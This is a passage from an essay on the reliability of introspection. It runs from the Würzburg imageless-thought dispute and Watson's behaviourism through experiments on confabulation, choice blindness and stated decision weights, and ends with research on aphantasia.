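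Dürr, one of Bühler's two main observers, came to agree. He wrote that he had often felt he was only putting his thoughts into words, as people do in conversation, and not describing them as a psychologist should. This is the most damaging evidence against Bühler, because Dürr had made many of the reports himself, but it doesn't show that Dürr had overlooked any images. And if K.'s thought really contained no colours, sounds or bodily feelings, it is hard to see how he could have described it except by saying what it was about. When Titchener asked for another kind of description, he came close to assuming that there must be sensory material to describe.

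Titchener's other explanation was that images fade with practice, just as a skilled pianist stops thinking about single notes. A thought that once relied on vivid images might come to rely on a faint bodily feeling, and in some people perhaps on something they could no longer analyse. He was willing to call this a "secondary element", as long as other people could still trace theirs back to images. The explanation is plausible, but it let him accept almost any report from Würzburg without giving up his theory.

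### Why neither side could correct the other

If Marbe's observer turned over the wrong weight, Marbe could show him the mistake by weighing both. Nobody could check K.'s report of his thought about Hegel this way, because K. would presumably have said yes after about six seconds whether or not a faint image had passed through his mind. If K. reported no image, Titchener could say he had missed it. If Titchener reported one, Bühler could say it had merely accompanied the thought. Neither reply is absurd. Titchener himself said that music always played in his head when he read a book, and he was not aware of making any use of it.

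By contrast, anyone could see the effect Watt discovered, that answers changed with the task a person was given. Titchener welcomed this result, although he rejected Bühler's. Researchers at the two laboratories could agree about what determined a person's answer, but not about what the person had experienced while producing it.

Training made the dispute harder to settle. Observers at Cornell learned to look for sensations instead of talking about objects. In Würzburg the psychologists served as observers in one another's experiments and shared a vocabulary. For example, August Messer's long 1906 study had six observers, three of whom had taken part in Watt's experiments, including Watt himself. Messer's observers already used the term "conscious attitude" in their reports. He also told them to count something as a judgement only if a full statement could express it, as in "the river is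 wide". They then reported that judging involved connecting a subject with what they said about it, and Titchener commented that Messer had got out pretty much what he had put in. Observers do need practice, since beginners miss things, but nobody could tell whether practice had made an observer more accurate or had only taught him what his colleagues expected.

The laboratories could have exchanged observers, or given unlabelled reports from both to someone with no stake in the dispute. That might have shown whether the observers had different experiences or only described similar experiences differently, but it would not have settled whether a person who reported no image had overlooked one.

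### Did the observers really disagree?

Monson and Hurlburt (1993) argued in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* (summarised in the Brains blog post *Imageless Thought*) that observers in both camps described experiences we could fairly call imageless thoughts. Psychologists who did not believe in such thoughts then explained the descriptions away, for instance by saying the observer had failed to analyse the thought or the images were too faint to describe. If so, the theorists disagreed much more than their observers did.

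Titchener recounts an exchange that supports this. James Angell, an American psychologist, described understanding a sentence as a blur of word sounds with a "tingling sense of irradiating meaning", and meant this as an example of imagery. G. F. Stout, who believed in imageless thought, answered that this was exactly what he had in mind, so the two agreed on the description but not on what to call it.

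Titchener's own experience with shades of grey fits less well. He found that he sometimes recognised a shade by a quiver in his stomach, and sometimes without noticing anything in consciousness except the grey itself. He and Bühler could have agreed that he had recognised the shade without an image. But Bühler's observers said that something conscious remained when the images were gone, and Titchener said that nothing did for him. They disagreed about experience, unless one of them was using "conscious" in an unusual way. Having an image "too faint to describe" also differs from having no image.

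The post calls Monson and Hurlburt's discussion provocative, but neither scholarly nor theoretically deep, and its author had not checked their history. Russell Hurlburt also had a reason to want the old dispute set aside. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) worried that readers would dismiss his work as introspection. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) also report many thoughts that people experience without words, images or other symbols. The rereading is probably right about some of the reports. It shows that psychologists exaggerated their differences, but not that the differences were only verbal.

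### Where the laboratories agreed

Introspective psychologists had more success with simple sensory judgements. In the 1830s Ernst Weber had found that people could tell two lifted weights apart if they differed by about one part in forty. Someone holding 400 grams would need roughly 10 more to feel a change, an amount called the just noticeable difference. Other laboratories could repeat the measurement because the experimenter knew the true weights and could count the observer's mistakes. Psychologists also came to describe colours by hue, brightness and saturation (vividness), and could compare how different people matched and ordered the same samples. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, names psychophysics, the field that includes Weber's measurements, and perception as the parts of nineteenth-century introspective psychology that are of more than historical interest.

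Introspection may not deserve the credit. Someone who says that the left weight is heavier is judging the weight, not her own mind. Psychologists found it harder to agree about sensations themselves, such as how many basic colour sensations there are, or whether clearness is a property of a sensation in the way that intensity is. They agreed mostly where they could compare the observer's answers with something outside her.

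### Watson's attack

John B. Watson, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University who had made his name with studies of animals, wanted to get rid of introspection altogether. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) defined psychology as an objective science that aims to predict and control behaviour. He proposed that psychologists stop using words such as "consciousness" and "imagery" and study how people and animals respond to stimuli. He cited the arguments over imageless thought and conscious attitudes as a sign that the whole approach was flawed. He predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be arguing about such questions in two hundred years.

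Watson's best point was that when two laboratories got different results, chemists would suspect impure materials or a poor instrument, whereas in psychology "the attack is made upon the observer". This describes the dispute well, since Titchener blamed Bühler's results largely on the way his observers reported. But other sciences have had trouble with observers too. The Astronomer Royal dismissed an assistant at Greenwich in 1796 for recording the passage of stars almost a second late. Astronomers later found that even good observers differed in this way, and they were able to measure and correct for the differences by comparing several people's timings of the same event. Psychologists could do much the same for weights and colours, but not for a thought about Hegel, because only the person having the thought could observe it.

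The dispute gave Watson good reason to distrust reports about what thoughts are made of, at least until somebody found a way to check them. It gave him much less reason to reject reports of pains or of how a colour looks, where observers had not run into the same difficulty. It also gave no support to his own view of thinking. In *Image and Affection in Behavior*, Watson called imagery the "inner stronghold" of introspective psychology and admitted that behaviourism would have a serious problem if people thought in images. He denied that they did, and suggested that thinking consists largely of tiny movements of the speech muscles. Külpe and Titchener would both have rejected this, because they believed that thinking involves conscious experiences that psychology should explain.

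Watson had motives besides the dispute. He was tired of hearing that his animal research mattered only if it threw light on human consciousness, and he wanted a psychology with practical uses. Külpe had moved to Bonn in 1909, and the Würzburg side of the dispute had already largely stopped its work. Over the next two decades introspective studies became marginal. Psychologists went on measuring what people could see and hear, but they increasingly asked people whether a light had flashed rather than whether they had experienced a flash.

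## Do people know why they chose? Stockings, photographs and later tests

After Watson, psychologists mostly stopped asking people what their thoughts were made of, but they still asked them why they did things. By the 1970s researchers had asked people why they married, moved house or bought a particular detergent, and people usually answered readily. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, doubted that such answers came from introspection. Unlike Titchener and Bühler, they could check people's answers against experiments. If an experimenter varies one thing about a situation at random and people's choices change as a result, that thing influenced their choices, whatever they say about it.

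### Four pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose the ones further to the right. From left to right, the pairs received about 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes. The effect also appeared when they showed 378 people four different nightgowns.

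A shopper who said that the fourth pair had a finer knit was wrong, because the pairs were identical, but it is less clear that she was wrong to deny that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson did not know why people favoured the right, but suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing the first things they see. Ben Newell and David Shanks took up this idea in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. Suppose the shopper works from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and takes the newer one if she can't tell them apart. She will end up with the last pair because of how she breaks ties, and asking her about position won't show whether she knows that. Newell and Shanks argued that to test awareness fairly, researchers must ask about the information people actually used, and ask soon after the choice. Their account explains the denials fairly well, but it is weaker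 on the reasons people volunteered, because a shopper who knew that she couldn't tell the stockings apart could have said so.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The shopper might have accurately described how she handled each pair, hesitated and settled on one, but nobody asked her to. This is a good reason not to treat the stocking study as a test of all introspection about decisions. But people who ask someone why she chose something usually want to know what made the difference, and the shoppers could not tell them.

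### Influences people missed and influences they imagined

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's small experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was "Tide". On average, word pairs like this one doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter suggested that the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had.

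People also reported influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had added to the emotional impact. Students whose version left out the description were just as moved.

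Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions were poor too. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they thought would do nothing did matter. This supports their view, since it suggests that psychologists and participants relied on similar ideas about what affects people.

The individual results are less damaging to introspection than they look. If 20% of students say "Tide" after learning the word pair and 10% say it without learning the pair, about half of the students in the first group who say "Tide" would have said it anyway. A student who said she named Tide because her mother bought it may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that participants may often have named a more important cause than the one the experimenter had changed. They also accepted that some people may have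 denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, or reported one because the experimenter seemed to expect it. In 1978, Wilson and Nisbett described four experiments of this kind more fully and again found that people's reports were highly inaccurate.

### The job applicant

Mistakes alone cannot show where people's explanations come from, because a person might introspect badly. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows therefore ran an experiment that also measured how well outsiders could guess the same influences. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The file contained a letter of recommendation and a report of an interview, and the experimenters varied five things:

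- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive;
- whether it said that she had an excellent academic record;
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk;
- whether she had been in a serious car accident;
- whether the reader expected to meet her.

They used every combination of these, making 32 versions. Each participant read one version and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. The experimenters then calculated the actual effect of each item. For example, they took the average liking among women whose file mentioned the coffee and subtracted the average among women whose file did not. They also asked participants how much each item had influenced each rating.

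A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her. For each of the four ratings, Nisbett and Bellows used correlations to compare the average influence that participants reported for the five items with the average that observers predicted, and to compare both with the actual effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that one tends to rise as the other falls.

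| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. People commonly take a good academic record as a sign of intelligence. Participants were inaccurate about the other three ratings, and observers made much the same mistakes. For instance, participants did not realise how strongly the spilled coffee had affected their view of the applicant's flexibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

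Nisbett and Wilson thought participants and observers must have reached their answers in the same way, by asking what would plausibly influence such a judgement. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a much better test than checking whether people are right, because people can be right by using common knowledge rather than introspection.

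### What Nisbett and Wilson concluded

Nisbett and Wilson's more cautious claim in the 1977 article is that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements and choices, and that any introspective access they have is not enough to make such reports reliable. Their bolder claim is that even accurate reports do not come from introspection. They thought people rely on theories about causes, mostly learned from their culture, and are right when those theories happen to fit the case.

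When someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. He may then have checked his memory only to make sure his worst enemies were not there. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who theorise in this way still feel sure they are introspecting if the cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, whether or not it had any effect.

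They did not make either claim about attitudes or current sensations, which they thought people know better than an observer does. The passer-by knew she preferred the fourth pair of stockings, even though she was wrong about why. Carruthers later extended this kind of account to attitudes such as beliefs.

They also admitted that their experiments did not show that people could never be accurate about these processes. Showing that, they said, would require interrupting people mid-judgement, telling them to attend to their thinking, and training them to introspect. Their participants had only answered questions seconds or minutes after making a judgement.

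### What averages can hide

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson took wrong reports as evidence against introspection and said that people who reported correctly had just happened to pick the right explanation. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, since it would have counted against the theory if people had clearly done better than observers.

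Their statistical criticism is more serious. Nisbett and Bellows compared averages, but if people have private knowledge of what influences them, it should show up mainly in how they differ from one another. Suppose one participant warmed to the applicant because she had once spilled coffee at an interview herself, while another found the applicant careless. Each might know this about herself, but an observer could not guess it from a general question. Averaging the reports largely cancels out this knowledge and leaves the part that observers could have predicted. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant data and argued that the results were clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes.

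Each correlation also compared only five pairs of numbers, so it would have to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. The figures of 0.14 and 0.11 are therefore compatible with anything from complete ignorance to moderately good knowledge. The experiment showed that good guesses by outsiders can account for accurate reports, but it was a weak test of whether individual participants knew anything more.

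### Explanations after split-brain surgery

Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients gives a clearer case of someone explaining an action without access to its cause. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. After the operation, whatever a patient sees to the left of where he is looking reaches only the right half of his brain, and in most people the left half controls speech.

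In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen these, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

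The experimenters knew that the snow had led him to the shovel. The half of his brain that produced the explanation had no information about the snow, but he could see which picture his hand was pointing to. He explained his own action much as a bystander might have, and he showed no sign of guessing. So even a fluent, sincere explanation doesn't prove that a person has access to the cause. This case doesn't show that people with undamaged brains usually explain themselves this way, since surgery hasn't cut them off from the information they would need.

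### Swapped photographs

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues did something similar with healthy people in an experiment published in 2005. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up and explain their choice. In a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants pointed out the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials.

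In the rest, they usually explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing any. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had preferred. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the researchers found no significant difference between explanations from swapped and ordinary trials in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

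The man who mentioned the earrings cannot have been remembering why he made his choice, and must have built at least part of his explanation from the photograph in his hand. More troubling is the possibility that people do the same when nobody has tricked them. The similarity of the two sets of explanations is weak evidence for this, since a real memory and an invention could easily sound alike. The experimenters also questioned people after they had chosen, so a participant might have known his reason when he pointed and forgotten it when he saw the wrong face.

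Someone may also notice a swap and not mention it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half when the researchers asked afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and asked which in each pair was more beautiful. In eight of the thirty trials, the computer then displayed the rejected picture, and participants had to explain why they had chosen it.

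Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all thirty. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had mentioned no swaps during the trials, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had accepted the picture and made up reasons for it. Pupils tend to widen when a person is surprised, and participants' pupils widened more when the wrong picture appeared than when the right one did, whether or not they said anything.

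The results for faces were different. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, much like those Johansson and Hall had used. They reported about 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of those they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues point out that people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. Participants' pupils widened even at swaps that they neither reported nor later identified, which could mean that they had noticed and forgotten, or that their brains had registered a mismatch without their being aware of it.

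Grassi and colleagues seem to overstate their evidence of unspoken detection when they call it conclusive. A person who learns that there were swaps could look at a pair, remember which picture she chose and which one she had to explain, and only then realize that they were switched. But most participants in the first experiment had mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them, so many apparent confabulations on the computer may have come from people who had noticed and were playing along. It is harder to say how often this happened in the original experiment, where the card trick gave people less reason to suspect a computer error but may also have made them reluctant to accuse the person sitting opposite.

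Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with an added interview. After some of the choices, and before participants saw the photograph again, a trained interviewer helped them recall the moment of choosing and describe it step by step. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with help. The interview made people harder to fool, but it also gave them more time to think about the face they had chosen, which could have improved their memory of the face without giving them any insight into the decision. Nobody could check whether their descriptions of the decision were accurate.

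### When reports are likely to be accurate

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon published a model in 1980 and expanded it into a book in 1984. As Von Eckhardt notes, it identifies the conditions under which people's reports about their own thinking are reliable. According to the model, a person can accurately report information she is attending to at the time. If she says a telephone number aloud while dialling it, she is only voicing what is already in her attention. She can also describe a mental picture, though putting it into words may slow her down. Soon afterwards, she can still report much of what she attended to, but with the gaps and mistakes of memory that worried Wundt.

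Other questions are about information she never attended to. If someone asks how she recalled her mother's maiden name, she cannot say, because the name simply came to mind. If someone asks why she prefers the fourth pair of stockings, she may never have thought about where the pair was lying. In both cases she can only infer or guess. Asking people to explain themselves while they work may also change what they do, because they have to look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered.

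Hamilton and Sanford (1978) checked reports of this kind against response times. They showed people two letters, such as M and O, and asked whether the letters were in alphabetical order. After answering, people described how they had decided. Sometimes they said they had just known, and sometimes they said they had run through part of the alphabet, for example "L, M, N, O". If these reports were accurate, running through more letters should have taken longer. When people reported a run-through, their response times did rise with the number of letters they said they had recited. When they said they had just known, they answered quickly, and the distance between the letters made no difference to their response times.

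This is good evidence that people can sometimes describe how they reached an answer as well as the answer itself. If they had only noticed that they were slow and inferred that they must have run through the letters, that would not easily explain how they could say where they had started, or why the number of letters fitted the time so well. Bühler's observers had also reported just after answering and had given their times, but he had no theory that predicted how long a particular thought should take.

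Ericsson and Simon's model accounts for both the stockings and the letters, but it is hard to apply to ordinary choices. When someone chooses a flat, she probably attends to its size, its kitchen and the noise from the street. She may know that she thought about all three and still be wrong about how much each influenced her choice.

### How much did each feature count?

Psychologists had compared people's stated priorities with their actual choices before 1977. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971, much of it on clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers judging shares. They concluded that people had poor insight into how they used the information. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies found at least some match between what people said and what they did. They attributed this match to training. A stockbroker has learned how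 much weight to give a company's earnings, so she can recite the rule without introspecting. They proposed comparing her report with the weights she stated before seeing any shares, or with those she thought another broker would use.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of this type, which researchers have since adapted to language models. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, using a table that described each home on nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much they had cared about each feature. To check these reports, the researchers had to estimate from the choices alone how much each feature had counted.

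The idea is easier to see with two features. Suppose that each home has a score between 0 and 1 for its size and another for its kitchen. The simplest model says that a person gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

value = (weight of size × size score) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen score)

Home A scores 0.3 higher than home B for size but 0.6 lower for its kitchen. If the woman chooses A, then 0.3 times her weight for size is probably more than 0.6 times her weight for the kitchen, so size counts at least twice as much for her. Her next choice is between homes C and D. C scores 0.1 higher for size but 0.5 lower for its kitchen. She chooses D, so size probably counts less than five times as much as the kitchen. From these two choices, the researchers can estimate that size counts between two and five times as much as the kitchen, and further choices can narrow this range.

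People are not perfectly consistent, so a single choice does not rule anything out. The model therefore predicts only how likely each choice is:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person picks the home she values more. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If her weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, A is worth 0.105 more to her than B, and with a β of 10 she has about a 74% chance of choosing it. If the two weights were swapped, the chance would be about 2%. A computer searches for the weights and β that best fit all her choices together.

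Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chose by adding up weighted features like this. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants did. Others used a shortcut, such as going by one feature alone or treating every feature they cared about as equally important. The researchers therefore fitted six models to each person's choices. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly.

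Participants' reports matched the estimates well. Each person's correlation across the nine features averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Someone who uses only one feature gets a perfect score just by naming it, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants described their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

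The researchers then asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. So the experts underestimated how much people know about their own choices, though they were almost exactly right about how many people would describe their method correctly.

Nisbett and Wilson's own standard also requires participants to be more accurate than observers. Morris and colleagues recruited new participants as observers and paired each with someone from the earlier studies. Each observer saw that person's 100 choices, clicked on the same options, and then reported what the person had cared about. Observers earned more for more accurate reports, an incentive the original participants did not have. Observers still did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This was a fairer comparison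 than in the job-applicant study, because observers had much more information and the researchers scored each person separately.

### What this changes in the 1977 conclusion

These results count against Nisbett and Wilson's bolder claim, at least for choices like these. Participants knew something about their own weights that an attentive outsider could not work out from the same choices. But that knowledge may not come from introspection. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people could do better than observers because they know their own histories. A woman who has hated every small flat she has lived in can report that size matters to her without recalling any of her choices in the experiment.

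Morris and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that it is the whole explanation. If people were relying on what they already knew about themselves, those with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they were not. Observers also did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in traits such as age and background. These checks are helpful but indirect, because somebody can know that she hates small flats without having rented many. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a more direct check, which is to ask people for their weights before they make any choices. Participants in these studies reported their weights only afterwards.

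Nisbett and Wilson's cautious claim from 1977, that people often miss what influences them, still stands. They had also predicted that people would report accurately when the influences are easy to notice and plausible. Here, the nine features were on the screen in a table, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody asked them whether it mattered that a home appeared on the left or the right, and the researchers excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80% of the time. The study therefore did not test whether people notice the effect of position, which the stocking shoppers had missed. Morris and colleagues suggest testing a similar influence by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose and then asking them what changed.

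## How well do people describe their own experience? Vision, imagery and random sampling

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that shoppers knew why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but did not doubt that they knew what they were seeing or feeling at the time. Most philosophers who deny that introspection is infallible still think a careful person can get at least the broad outlines of her present experience right. Schwitzgebel (2007) disagrees in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*. He accepts that it is hard to be wrong about a severe pain, or about a bright red patch in the centre of one's view. But he thinks people make large and lasting mistakes about most other features of their experience, even when they are calm and take their time.

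He suspects that people feel confident because nobody corrects them. If the woman says that her keys are on the desk and they are not, she soon finds out, but she is unlikely ever to learn that her mental picture of the desk was less sharp than she said.

### How much of the desk looks clear?

Most people tell Schwitzgebel that when they look at a desk, perhaps a square foot of it looks sharp and detailed at any one moment. He takes a test of this from Daniel Dennett. A person draws a playing card without looking at it, stares at a point straight ahead, and holds the card at arm's length just outside their field of view. They then move it slowly towards the centre while keeping their eyes still. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can name its colour, suit and value. Our eyes pick out fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of the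 visual field, which is about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

The card test measures what people can see away from the centre, but their experience there could still be sharp if the brain fills in what the eyes miss. Schwitzgebel therefore also asks people to let their eyes roam over a book cover as usual while attending to the parts they are not looking at directly. Most people who try this eventually tell him that only a small, shifting area is clear and that everything around it is rather indistinct. He thinks they first said otherwise because they looked directly at each object, the stapler and then the pen, when they asked themselves whether it looked clear.

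Perhaps the people Schwitzgebel questioned were right at first, and he talked them out of it. Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, describes experiments in which people failed to notice drastic changes at the edges of their view. He takes this to mean that people can have intense, detailed experiences there even though their eyes supply little detail. Schwitzgebel can fairly reply that the same people sincerely gave two very different answers after reflecting in easy conditions, so they were wrong at least once unless their experience changed in between. But probably few of them had considered how wide their area of clear vision was before he asked, and people may do better on more familiar questions.

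### How vivid is a mental image?

Schwitzgebel has made a similar case about mental images. He asks people to picture the front of their house, then asks whether the chimney stays clear while they think about the front door, and whether the parts they are not thinking about are blurred or missing. Many people hesitate or change their minds.

In 1880 Francis Galton reported asking people to picture their breakfast table and describe the image. Some described an image as bright as the real scene, while many of the scientists he asked doubted that anyone had mental images. In 1973 David Marks published a questionnaire that researchers still use. People imagine sixteen things, such as a friend's face, and rate each image on a scale from no image to one as vivid as normal vision.

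If people differ as much as their ratings suggest, those with vivid images should do better at tasks that seem to require imagery, such as remembering the details of a picture or judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Marks found that people with high vividness ratings remembered pictures better. But later results were mixed, and many researchers found little or no relation between the ratings and performance. In 2002 Schwitzgebel took this as evidence that people are poor judges of their own imagery.

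The philosopher Rik Peels objected in 2016 that a missing correlation does not show that the ratings are wrong. Someone might work out how an object would look from behind by reasoning about its shape, without picturing it. Two people might also give the same rating to quite different experiences. *Vividness of mental imagery* notes that many experiments seem to rest on the assumption that anyone who can visualise sees the image in front of them, as if on a screen, when some people's images may have no such location. So this evidence shows that the questionnaire is a poor predictor of performance on these tasks, but it does not explain why.

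### People who report no images

Researchers learned more by studying people at the end of the scale where mental imagery is weak or absent. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the lifelong absence of imagery aphantasia. Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images* puts the share of people with weak or absent imagery at about 4%. Many of them discover it by accident. Mac Shine, a neuroscientist in Sydney, learned in 2013 that he was unusual when he told colleagues that he saw nothing with his eyes closed.

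People with aphantasia do fairly well on standard memory tests and can match rotated objects. They might therefore have images like everyone else's but describe them differently. To test this, researchers needed a sign of imagery that did not depend on people's descriptions.

Joel Pearson and his colleagues used binocular rivalry to measure mental imagery. If one eye sees green stripes and the other sees red stripes, people usually see one pattern and then the other, rather than a mixture. Pearson found that imagining one of the patterns beforehand makes people more likely to see that one first. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Pearson used this method to compare 15 people who reported having no imagery (aphantasia) with 209 people from the general population. On each trial, participants spent several seconds trying to imagine one of the patterns and were then shown both for less than a second.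 The comparison group tended to see the pattern they had tried to imagine. The group with aphantasia saw it about half the time, as expected by chance.

People who believe they have vivid images might say that they saw whatever they had imagined. To check for this, the researchers sometimes showed both eyes the same fake display, half red and half green. Someone who was only repeating what she had imagined should have done so on these trials too.

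People have less control over their pupils than over their answers. In 2022 Lachlan Kay, Keogh, Pearson and a colleague showed bright and dark shapes to 42 people with ordinary imagery and 18 with aphantasia, then asked them to imagine the shapes against a plain background. In people with ordinary imagery, pupils were smaller when they imagined bright shapes than when they imagined dark ones, and the difference was larger in those who reported more vivid images. People with aphantasia showed no such effect, although their pupils reacted normally to the real shapes. Their pupils widened when they had to imagine four shapes instead of one, which suggests they were making an effort.

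Emotional reactions fit the same pattern. In a 2021 experiment, 24 people with ordinary imagery sweated more as they read frightening stories in the dark, while 22 people with aphantasia showed almost no increase. Both groups reacted to frightening photographs. *Missing images*, a review of research on memory, reports that people with aphantasia also recall fewer details from their own lives, though this applies to times and places as well as sights.

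These groups were small and made up of volunteers, and the averages do not show that every individual described her imagery correctly. Still, if the groups differed only in how they used words, it would be a strange coincidence for their pupils to differ too. Schwitzgebel had doubted that human experience could vary as much as people's reports do, since human feet and livers are all built much alike. But he added that bodily or behavioural differences matching the reports would weaken this doubt, and researchers have found some in people with aphantasia.

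There is also fairly good evidence that people can tell, at least roughly, which of their own images are stronger, even if a questionnaire about images in general is a poor guide. In 2011 Pearson and two colleagues asked people to rate how vivid each image was just before the rivalry display appeared. People were more likely to see the pattern they had imagined when they had rated the image as vivid.

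### Do they have images without noticing?

Several research groups have since looked for imagery in the brains of people who report none, using a method called decoding. They scan activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes input from the eyes, and train a computer program to tell from that activity what a person is seeing or trying to imagine. They then test the program on new recordings. If it does better than chance, the activity carries information about what the person saw or tried to imagine.

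Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery while they looked at red and green striped patterns and then tried to imagine them. A program was about equally accurate in both groups at identifying from the scans which pattern a person was trying to imagine. But when the researchers trained the program on activity from *seeing* the patterns, it could identify what people with ordinary imagery were imagining, but not what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine.

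Pearson, who took part in the study, concludes in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia form an unconscious representation of the image. Scholz, Monzel and Liu object to calling this unconscious imagery, because it lacks imagery's usual resemblance to perception. Their objection is reasonable, since a person who merely thinks "the red one" might also produce activity that a program could recognise. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* adds that the researchers did not track people's eyes in the scanner, so small eye movements could have contributed to the signal.

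Giulia Cabbai and her colleagues had found nearly the opposite. They played sounds such as a dog barking and could decode what people were hearing from activity in the visual cortex, even in people with aphantasia, who reported seeing nothing. When they asked people to picture the source of the sound, they could no longer decode it in those with aphantasia. Cabbai told Scientific American that she found this puzzling.

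Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, agree with Chang's group. They scanned four people, three of them with aphantasia, in four sessions each, and could decode the tilt of striped patterns that the participants saw, remembered or imagined. They think aphantasia may be a problem with experience and not with forming representations. However, the sample is very small, and the cue for what to imagine was a double-headed arrow with the same tilt as the pattern, so some of the signal may have come from the arrow.

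Jianghao Liu and his colleagues found that a visual area involved in imagery was less well connected to the front of the brain in people with aphantasia. Liu, who co-wrote the reply to Chang's group, thinks that visual information has to be combined and amplified before a person experiences an image.

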